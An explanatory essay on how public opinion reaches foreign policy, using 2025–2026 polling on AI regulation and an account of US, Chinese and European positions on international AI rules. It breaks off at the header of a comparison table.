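# Why public support for international AI rules rarely shapes foreign policy

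## How public opinion can reach foreign policy

International AI rules are commitments between states on how governments and companies develop or use artificial intelligence. Pollsters in many countries find majorities who want governments to regulate AI, and often to do so together, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have avoided binding commitments. On September 22, 2026, for example, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme", as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). Later that week, Quinnipiac University polled American adults, and 91% of them thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Political scientists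 have long asked how a president's position can differ so much from what voters tell pollsters, and most of their answers concern the steps between a survey response and a government decision.

### What counts as an international rule

Quinnipiac asked about guardrails in the United States, while Trump was speaking of oversight from outside it. A person can want domestic guardrails and be indifferent to outside oversight, so it helps to separate the legal forms.

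A treaty binds states under international law. Governments sign it, and in many democracies a legislature must approve it before it takes effect. An agreement to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems could be a treaty, like the climate convention that states signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. A voluntary declaration creates no legal duty for the governments that endorse it, so a later government can drop it. Both count here as international AI rules if they commit states to something about how AI is developed or used.

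A declaration on AI can favor using the technology over restricting it. In June 2026 the United States unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which presented AI as something for governments to exploit more than to restrict. The administration rejected a global governance framework on the same occasion, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

A domestic law binds people and companies within one state's jurisdiction, and that state can amend it alone. An act of Congress requiring safety tests, however strict, would therefore fall outside the definition unless the United States had promised other states that it would pass it. The deal that Trump announced with technology executives in late September 2026 also falls outside the definition, because no other state is a party to it. The executives agreed to voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules.

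### Saying yes and caring

Support is the share of people who say they favour a policy when asked. In October 2026, for example, 70% of Germans told the polling institute Forsa that worldwide AI rules were "very important", according to *Umfrage*, a report in the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung. They gave up nothing by answering this way, and could have called pensions, defence and rail punctuality very important too.

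Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they judge politicians or vote, regardless of their position on it. Asking people to choose between issues measures salience better than asking whether they support a policy. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, but only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Even this measure is indirect, since people can name a priority and then vote on something else.

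An average also doesn't show how unevenly people care. The issue public for AI policy is the minority who care strongly about it and follow it, such as an engineer who knows how her senator voted on a testing bill or an illustrator who writes to a minister whenever a copyright proposal comes up. These people may disagree with one another or with the majority, but they are the most likely to notice what a government does.

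The two remaining terms describe governments. Responsiveness is the extent to which governments change policy because public opinion has changed, or because they expect it to change. Congruence is agreement between policy and majority opinion, whatever the cause. If a government signs an AI safety agreement that 60% of its citizens favour, policy and opinion are congruent. If ministers had planned to refuse but signed because the polls alarmed them, the government was also responsive. If they had decided to sign before anyone took a poll, and would have signed whatever the public thought, the government was not responsive.

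### Three routes from voters to leaders

Republics deliberately put some distance between leaders and voters. *War and Democratic Constraint*, a book on why public opinion binds some leaders in foreign policy and not others, starts from this design, in which citizens delegate power for a limited time. Delegation gives representatives room for considered decisions, but in the longer run they must reflect citizens' deeper preferences or lose office. Public opinion can still influence leaders in three ways.

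The most direct route is selection. Voters choose a leader who already shares their view, and the leader then acts on conviction without needing to consult polls. For this to work on AI, candidates have to differ on it and voters have to see the difference. American voters have limited help with this, since 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Selection is also imprecise, because a citizen's single vote has to cover taxes, health care, immigration and every other issue as well as an AI treaty.

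Anticipation works on leaders already in office, who estimate how voters will react to a decision and adjust it beforehand to avoid punishment or earn a reward. It does not require anyone to lose an election, which makes it potentially powerful and hard to observe. Leaders who will not face voters again can also have reasons to anticipate their reactions. In *Paying Attention to Foreign Affairs*, a study of how American presidents take account of the public, Knecht (2010) points out that an unpopular foreign policy can lower a president's approval and so hurt the domestic agenda, and that a departing president may still want to help a chosen successor.

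Organised citizens can also put pressure on officials between elections. They petition, protest, donate, brief journalists, testify to committees and visit legislators' offices, and most of those who do so belong to the issue public. Even if they are few, their reaction is certain and specific, while the wider electorate's is vague and may never come. They can also give officials more reason to anticipate voters' reactions, by telling other voters what a government has done. But anyone with the means can do the same, including firms and activists on the other side, and Knecht describes a strand of research in which leaders pay little attention to mass opinion but are quite sensitive to interest groups, business leaders and partisans.

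### What anticipation needs

Most hopes that polls will move governments on AI rest on anticipation, since elections are infrequent and seldom turn on one issue. The mechanism asks for a good deal. For international AI rules, six conditions matter:

1. People hold a view on the policy itself. Wanting regulation is not yet wanting an agreement with other states. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong support for regulation in seven countries but no clear preference among Americans for international over national rules. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans did favour multinational forms of oversight, along with public-private partnerships. A leader who dislikes the idea can pick the survey that suits.

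2. The view weighs in their vote. Knecht expects presidents to be most sensitive to opinion when many people are paying attention and a large majority wants the same thing. A large majority that is looking elsewhere exerts much less pressure.

3. They can tell who is responsible. This is harder abroad than at home. When talks fail, each government can blame the other, and a president can blame the legislature that would have had to approve the result. Blame also needs somewhere to go. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate of 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers of any policy area. A voter who thinks the alternative would have done no better has little reason to switch.

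4. Officials perceive the view correctly. A leader reacts to what he or she believes voters think, and that belief comes from advisers, lobbyists, party activists and angry letters as well as from polls. Officials can misjudge how many people favour a policy or how much those people care. Either mistake is enough to make a real majority politically harmless, and in principle an imagined backlash can stop a policy that voters would have welcomed.

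5. Competing pressures do not outweigh it. The chief one in Washington is rivalry with China, which is central to Trump's refusal to slow AI development, as Garekar explained in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Voters supply part of this pressure themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how respondents ranked that aim against safety.

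6. Other states make agreement possible. Political scientists call this kind of negotiation a two-level game, because a leader must satisfy foreign counterparts and domestic actors at the same time. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but both it and the United States abstained when more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, as Roytburg noted. A government can satisfy its voters on a domestic law by passing one. It cannot sign a treaty alone.

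The conditions combine more like factors in a multiplication than items in a sum. To take invented numbers, suppose that of a hundred people who voted for a president, seventy favour an AI treaty, ten oppose it and twenty have no view. One in five of the supporters, or fourteen people, cares enough to desert the president over the treaty, but only half of those know that the president is blocking it. Refusing to sign therefore loses seven votes. The opponents feel more strongly. Half of them would desert the president for signing, and all of those would hear about it, so signing loses five votes. A president who cared only about votes would sign.

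If everything else stays the same but the negotiations are so obscure that only two of the fourteen work out who is blocking the treaty, refusing loses the president two votes and signing still loses five, so the president refuses. Public support has not changed, and a poll would still show a majority of seven to one. The result is much the same if fewer voters care or if the president's advisers underestimate how many do. These vote counts hardly matter if the other side will not sign, except that voters might still punish a leader for not having tried.

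In real cases, the conditions can hold at one moment and fail at the next. Knecht divides a foreign policy decision into five stages: defining the problem, generating options, deciding, implementing and reviewing. He argues that, outside a crisis, public interest peaks around the most visible decision and then fades. The Rio climate convention fits this pattern. Over 60% of Americans thought their country should commit to it even at a cost of billions of dollars, and the first Bush administration signed it, but two years later American emissions had risen. Public interest in an AI treaty would probably fade in the same way, since the evening news covers signing ceremonies but generally not data centre inspections.

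### Why agreement does not prove influence

Studies of American foreign policy find a strong correlation between what the public prefers and what leaders choose. Knecht gives three explanations for this correlation, and only one involves leaders giving in to voters. Presidents may have persuaded the public to support a decision they had already made. Leaders and citizens may think alike, because voters picked someone with their own outlook or because everyone reacted to the same event. Or leaders may have set aside their own preference and followed public opinion.

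The war in Kosovo shows how easy it is to mistake public support that followed a policy for support that caused it. In early 1999 only 46% of Americans approved of using force to protect Kosovo's Albanians from Serbian ethnic cleansing. President Bill Clinton intervened anyway, and by the end of the conflict approval of his decision had reached 68%. Anyone who compared policy with opinion at that point would have found them in agreement, and might have credited the public with a decision it had not backed when Clinton made it. Knecht does see public influence on how the war was fought, since Clinton chose a low-risk strategy to limit American casualties and so win support at home.

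By Knecht's standard, showing influence on a sitting leader requires evidence that the leader would have preferred something else and that public opinion caused the change, rather than allies, lobbyists, officials or Congress. The Rio signature is a fairly good candidate because the Bush administration considered the treaty fundamentally flawed but signed it anyway. Records that clear are rare, and few leaders want to admit that a poll changed their minds. Experiments offer a way around this problem. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) presented members of the Israeli parliament with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they told them about public opinion, so systematic differences in the answers can be attributed to that information. The limitation is that the crisis was not real. Showing influence through selection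 instead requires evidence that voters chose the winner at least partly for that policy.

In China, public opinion and policy on AI match in one respect, though no election produced the match. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred government to company authority over AI, and the Chinese state's approach agrees with them on this point. China has no competitive national elections through which citizens could have imposed that preference. The government may have taken this preference into account for other reasons, such as fear of unrest, or its own messages may have shaped the preference. The match alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

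A mismatch between policy and public opinion also doesn't show that opinion had no influence. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy is badly out of line with what Americans want, but opinion could still have moved policy some distance without closing the gap. Trump's September deal with the AI companies came while his hands-off approach was under growing pressure after a run of security breaches, and it fell well short of the binding standards that most respondents favoured. Nobody outside the White House can say with confidence whether he would have asked the companies for less if voters had been calmer.

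## What people say about international AI rules, and how firmly

People who tell a pollster that AI needs rules haven't had to choose between different rules. Lundgren and Tallberg gave people that choice in December 2025 through a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents compare proposals with randomly varied features. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In five of the seven countries, respondents leaned towards international rules over national ones. The exceptions were China and the United States, the two countries whose absence would most weaken an agreement on advanced AI.

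### An experiment in seven countries

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was made by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. In one sample pair, one proposal was a national safety measure made by government authorities, and the other was an international innovation measure made by technology firms. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, then rated both from 1 to 7.

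A single choice of this kind reveals very little, because someone who picks the first proposal may care about safety, trust governments more than firms, or want foreigners kept out. But the features vary at random, so international proposals had a safety purpose about as often as national ones did. If people pick the international proposals more often over thousands of choices, the international level must be the reason.

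The purpose of the rules mattered most. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time versus 44%. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, at roughly three points. Both figures understate the preferences a little because, on any given feature, the two proposals were the same in about 43% of pairs, and those pairs can't reveal a preference on that feature. Without them, the split is roughly 60 to 40 for safety and 53 to 47 for international rules. Respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale on average, so many who chose international rules would probably have accepted national ones.

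The country results differ more on the level of the rules than on their purpose:

| Country | Agreement that "AI requires regulation" (mean, 1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | International |
| China | 5.59 | Leans to safety, but not clearly | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | International |
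| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |

"No clear preference" means that the difference among about 2,000 Americans was too small to tell from chance. It does not mean that Americans dislike international rules. They may be indifferent, or those who want such rules may be cancelling out those who oppose them. Across the whole sample, people who accept some loss of national sovereignty to solve global problems leaned further towards international rules, while left-right ideology made no difference.

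Lundgren and Tallberg connect the American and Chinese results to the two countries' lead in AI, and point to similar patterns in opinion on trade and the environment. This explanation is plausible because a country that is ahead has more to lose from shared limits. But seven countries are too few to test it properly, and China differs from the others in many ways. People in an autocracy may also be wary of telling a survey company that they want authority moved abroad.

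The preference for international rules was modest for AI in the workplace and in policing, and stronger for AI in warfare, where one country's decisions most obviously affect people in another.

The experiment also shows that many people do not hold these views firmly. Respondents chose whichever proposal appeared first on the screen about 56% of the time. Position influenced them about as much as the difference between safety and innovation did, and far more than the difference between national and international. Random placement keeps this from biasing the results, but layout would not so easily sway a person with a firm view on international rules. The preference for international rules was also about three points stronger when a topic came third than when it came first, a gap roughly as large as the average preference. Some respondents may have been forming their opinions as they answered.

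Inattentive respondents are a lesser worry. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction in a question about news sources, telling people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and about 39% failed to follow it. Preferences were the same or slightly stronger among those who followed it.

### What Americans want from other countries

A survey by Sargent and colleagues seems at first to contradict the American result. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Of those who named a type of organisation, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership.

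This does not show majority support for an international agreement, for three reasons. First, the most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as having no opinion, although it could also come from people who trust nobody on the list. Second, a public-private partnership need not involve another country. Third, operating AI systems is different from regulating them. A respondent might support an AI laboratory run by several countries, as European states run the physics centre CERN, without wanting the United States to accept limits on its own companies.

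Wanting America to lead in AI doesn't seem to rule out wanting to cooperate. Among the Americans surveyed, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at six or higher out of ten. Those who rated it higher were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", though they were also more likely to choose every other arrangement over it. People more concerned about Chinese leadership tended to prefer the US government or private firms, and their concern had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership. People who thought it more important to monitor advanced AI, many of whom presumably also worry about Chinese leadership, were more likely to choose the multinational option.

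In *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, the AI Policy Institute asked more directly whether the United States should work with other countries on "shared safety standards for advanced AI". Respondents first read that supporters think AI risks cross borders and that shared standards would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read that opponents fear foreign influence over American companies, and slower progress while China continues without restrictions. 55% were in favour, 26% against and 19% unsure.

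This majority is thin, given a margin of error of 4.2 points. Republicans split 49% to 33%, a plurality in support. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the same survey, compares Democrats and Republicans on 15 measures, and shared standards with other countries had the lowest support in both parties. Shared standards are also one of the milder forms of international AI rules, since they could be voluntary and would not necessarily stop anyone from building anything.

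Americans were more supportive of a much more demanding proposal on weapons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. According to its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. The proposal included a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban, according to the programme's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Democrats and Republicans hardly differed, at 77% and 75%.

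Before deciding, respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against the treaty, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that it could give an advantage to enemies who kept using such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, so many respondents must have found both sides convincing before they supported the treaty.

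The treaty with an enforcement agency was probably more popular than shared standards mainly because of its subject. A machine that decides whom to kill is easier to picture and to object to than an "advanced AI system". This explanation fits the seven-country finding about warfare. But the surveys also differed in whom they sampled and how much they explained, so the subject may not explain all of the 19-point difference. Support for the weapons treaty had also fallen from 81% in 2024. The programme calls this a small decline, which is fair, but support for its domestic proposals changed less.

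The briefing makes these answers more considered but less typical. They show what Americans might think after reading the best case on each side. Most voters have read neither case, and a president thinking about the next election has to anticipate how those voters will react.

### Too fast, but then what?

The most familiar polling result of 2026 is that Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow reported that 64% held this view in an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Only 8% of all respondents thought development was too slow.

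Other pollsters had found much the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. In a poll for The Economist at the turn of May and June, YouGov (2026) found majorities for "too quickly" among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and a similar question earlier in May had produced 71%. People without a view do not seem to be inflating these shares. In the Pew survey, 16% said they were not sure, while the three answers about pace in the AP-NORC survey add up to nearly everyone. Yet the share who thought AI was advancing too fast was almost the same in both. The AP-NORC survey instead had more people who were content with the pace or wanted it faster.

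But someone who says AI is moving "too fast" might want Congress to require safety tests, American companies to pause, or every country to slow down together. Only the last of these needs an agreement between states. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

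The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported a more specific proposal, an immediate pause on advanced AI development until it was proved safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. Respondents could support both proposals, so the result doesn't show how many would still want a pause if they could have strict regulation instead.

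The AI Policy Institute tested this by asking the same people about a ban twice, describing it in nearly the same way each time. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until further research had proved that they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation of AI systems, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures for companies, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. So at least 42% of respondents preferred the ban to no regulation but did not choose it over safety measures.

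Either 63% or 21% of likely voters chose to ban more powerful AI, depending on the alternative they were offered, so quoting either figure without its alternative would be misleading. The institute interprets the 63% as more a rejection of the unregulated option than a call for prohibition, which seems right. It found a similar pattern for local data centres, where support for a ban dropped from 57% to 38% once respondents could choose data centres with AI guardrails.

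In the institute's polling, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans, often called superintelligence, before showing that they can control it. That is much higher than support for the ban when the alternative was guardrails, partly because this statement is much easier to accept. It offers no competing policy, and it leaves open who would judge whether a company had shown control, which could be the company's own board, an American regulator or an international body.

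The Future of Life Institute asked Americans who should determine how such systems develop. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. This suggests that the word "international" does not put Americans off. However, a scientific organisation is very different from a commitment between governments, and respondents may have chosen the international organisations because they are scientific rather than because they are international.

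### Rules at home and rivalry with China

Support for domestic rules is much clearer. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether the government was doing enough to regulate how people and companies use AI. Only 13% said yes, while 74% said no, up from 69% a year earlier. In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026). In the AI Policy Institute survey, likely voters preferred mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

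None of these questions involves another country. But domestic rules may slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on, and some pollsters have asked respondents about this risk. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters, when forced to choose in April, wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Fox News found a wider margin in December 2025, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), with eight in ten voters favouring careful development to manage potential risks and two in ten preferring rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

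The wording of the Fox choice slightly favors caution over speed, since few people want to oppose being "careful". But the pattern is similar when people rate each goal separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave competition with China the same importance. This difference in strength of feeling helps explain how Quinnipiac could find in September that large majorities wanted both guardrails and a lead over China.

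Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but how much they appear to care also depends on the response scale. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 43% answered "extremely" or "very" important. That is well below the 72% who gave a rating of six or more out of ten in Sargent and colleagues' survey. But another 34% told Pew it was "somewhat" important, and people who feel that way could easily choose a six or seven on the ten-point scale.

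Voters also care about keeping AI from adversaries. The AI Policy Institute asked them whether it mattered more to keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage, or to give developers the freedom to innovate. They chose the first by 71% to 17%. They also favoured restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 64% to 16%. Many people who would accept slower companies apparently would not accept helping a rival catch up. A president can therefore cite public opinion to refuse an agreement, using these answers, or to sign one, using the answers to the trade-off questions.

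An agreement that bound China would change the trade-off, because American companies would no longer slow down alone. Survey researchers could measure how much support depends on China by randomly dividing a sample into three groups and describing the same limits to one as an American law, to another as an agreement with allies, and to the third as an agreement that China had also joined. The surveys here do not answer this question. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals named no participating states, and neither did the "multinational partnership" in Sargent and colleagues' list. The AI Policy Institute's question about shared standards mentioned China only as a country that might continue without restrictions, so its 55% is closer to a measure of support for an agreement among allies.

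Americans might still worry if China signed an agreement. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements to limit AI development. They would worry about cheating if China joined, as well as about falling behind if it didn't. Inspections might ease the worry about cheating, as the UN agency may have done for the autonomous weapons treaty, but the 74% who backed that treaty were not asked whether they trusted China to obey it.

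### How much the answers can bear

Several features of these surveys could make public opinion look firmer than it is. One is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement they hear. When the AI Policy Institute asked people about three statements on controlling AI, between 82% and 86% agreed with each. Support was 65% when it described a formal safety review of advanced models and gave an argument for and against. The proposals differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of agreement bias. But the most popular statement, that there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch'" for the most powerful systems, specified no mechanism or cost. Hardly anybody would object to it, so a politician learns little from the fact that 86% agreed.

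Question order may also have made respondents more favourable to cooperation. In the institute's published questionnaire, they reached the question on shared international standards after agreeing or disagreeing that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI.

Sponsors matter because they choose the questions and the headline. Time has described the AI Policy Institute as a nonprofit that advocates more caution, and the Future of Life Institute wants limits on the systems it asks about, so the full wording of their questions is better evidence than their summaries. Bias is less of a worry on the main domestic question, where other sponsors have found similar results. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute survey, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible, which is close to what Fox News found the following year.

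America's New Majority Project, a sponsor with the opposite emphasis, found something similar. It asked people whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The warning raised support by 14 points, but only to 33%.

Many respondents also know little about AI policy. In a Pew Research Center survey, a third of Americans were not sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, 36% thought China was ahead, and only 12% thought the United States was. Views about whether to risk a US lead cannot be very settled when so few people believe it exists, and some who chose safety over leadership may have felt they were giving up little.

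However, low knowledge does not seem to produce support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions about AI, and people who answered all of them correctly supported regulation more than others did. In the Maryland survey, 79% favoured a compulsory government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives, even after majorities had found the arguments against such regulation convincing.

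Defenders of the polls can therefore reply that support survives almost every way of asking. The AI Policy Institute makes this argument with eight questions about federal oversight, some asking respondents to choose between two approaches and others asking whether they support or oppose a single proposal. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and was always at least two and a half times the share who chose the alternative or opposed the proposal. This reply is convincing for domestic oversight, because majorities have supported it even when different pollsters varied the wording, the drawbacks mentioned and the samples.

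The reply does not apply to every other topic in the same polls. Support for the institute's own ban fell by two-thirds when guardrails were offered as the alternative. The institute's report includes only one wording of the question on shared international standards, compared with eight on federal oversight. The 55% result for international standards may be firm, but pollsters have hardly tested it, so there is little reason yet to assume it is.

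### Which majorities hold

It is safe to say that most Americans support government safety rules for AI, including compulsory ones, and think AI is developing too fast. It is fairly safe to say that most would accept some risk to the American lead if the alternative were weak rules. It is not safe to say that most support a ban or pause by the United States alone, because most people who support one under some question wordings prefer regulation when that is also an option.

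Whether Americans want international AI rules depends on what the rules are for and what they replace. A clear majority of people who have heard both sides support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Shared safety standards for advanced AI have narrow majority support. When people choose between national and international regulation of AI in general, neither gets a majority. Support for an international pause that includes China remains largely unmeasured.

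In other countries, the direction of public opinion is more certain than how far it leans. Germans are perhaps the clearest case, since they preferred international rules in the experiment and a large majority told Forsa that worldwide rules were very important. British, Brazilian, Indian and South African respondents leaned slightly the same way, but this was a forced choice and does not show that most of them would insist on a treaty. The available evidence from China suggests public support for strong regulation under national control, so it does not support the claim that people in both leading AI powers are asking their governments for a deal.

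## What governments have done, and how rivalry and ratification limit them

Since early 2025, the United States has rejected nearly every proposal for global AI governance, while agreeing to talks with China about particular dangers. China has signed international declarations and called for shared rules. The European Union has signed too, while the United Kingdom's position has been less clear. None of the four has promised other states that it will limit the most powerful AI systems.

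### Paris, the UN and New Delhi

The declaration from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 had no legal force, so it required little of governments. Its text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to member states dated three days before the summit opened. The declaration called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and China backed it, according to DW (2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

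Vice President JD Vance used his visit to warn that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. The declaration imposed no regulations, however, and the main obstacle seems to have been its wording. Washington objected to phrases about the sustainable and inclusive use of AI, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, which cites Politico. A British government spokesperson gave almost the opposite reason, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, as CSIS notes. That could have been the sincere view of a government that wanted stronger rules, but it may also have suited one that did not want to disagree publicly with Washington.

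In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which states discuss rules. Neither can order a government to do anything. The dialogue covers safe development, poorer countries' lack of AI capacity and the compatibility of national rules, among other subjects, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes that the dialogue's opening session in New York left out military uses. Geneva hosted the first full dialogue in July 2026, as 정 reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026), a Korean account of that year's General Assembly.

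The United States objected much more strongly than these modest powers would suggest. The day before the dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted the change of tone. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, while China and most European countries voted in favour.

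There is a case for objecting early, because a panel's findings can become the basis for rules, and countries without leading AI companies far outnumber those with them in the General Assembly. At the New Delhi summit that same month, Kratsios argued more broadly that AI could not bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China, the United Kingdom and dozens of other countries. This did not contradict Kratsios's argument, because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

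### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026, the pressure on Washington came from the AI industry. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down together. Garekar reported that he wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call.

Trump answered the next day, saying "we can put guardrails" on AI but giving no specifics. He told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that AI needed some safety measures but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat".

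David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and said that worried companies could slow down on their own. But Amodei had already argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. The suspicion about his motives is harder to dismiss, although the rules could still be good even if they benefited him.

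Ten days after Amodei's call, Trump said at the UN that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and he wanted the Justice Department to watch the technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had just proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and asked the leading countries to share information about new dangers. Roytburg reported that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI were heading to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump was rejecting.

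American officials have given at least three reasons for refusing international AI rules: competition with China, slower economic growth and distrust of international bodies. If China accepted the same limits, only the first reason would become much weaker. The administration does accept some uses of government power over AI. In June it used export controls to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards.

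### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States has been more willing to deal with China than with the UN. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

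China and the United States may want different things from talks on AI. In an earlier round, China treated AI as another subject that could help stabilise the relationship, much as it had climate change, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans wanted to manage specific security risks.

Trump and Xi met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to an international AI rule under Trump, and it concerns the subject on which Americans most clearly favour a treaty.

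The understanding is much weaker than the treaty that Americans supported in the Maryland survey, which a UN agency would enforce. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of only "major" operations, and the narrower wording could leave smaller strikes to machines. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi urged coordination to keep AI under human control, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

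At the same summit Trump repeated his opposition to regulation, though reports differ on how broad that opposition was. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) quotes White House pool reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Only the first position would leave room for strong American rules.

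Rivalry continued during the talks. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding, but he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Where policy and opinion agree

Comparing these positions with the seven-country experiment gives a mixed picture:

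| Government | Accepted | Refused or avoided | Measured opinion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
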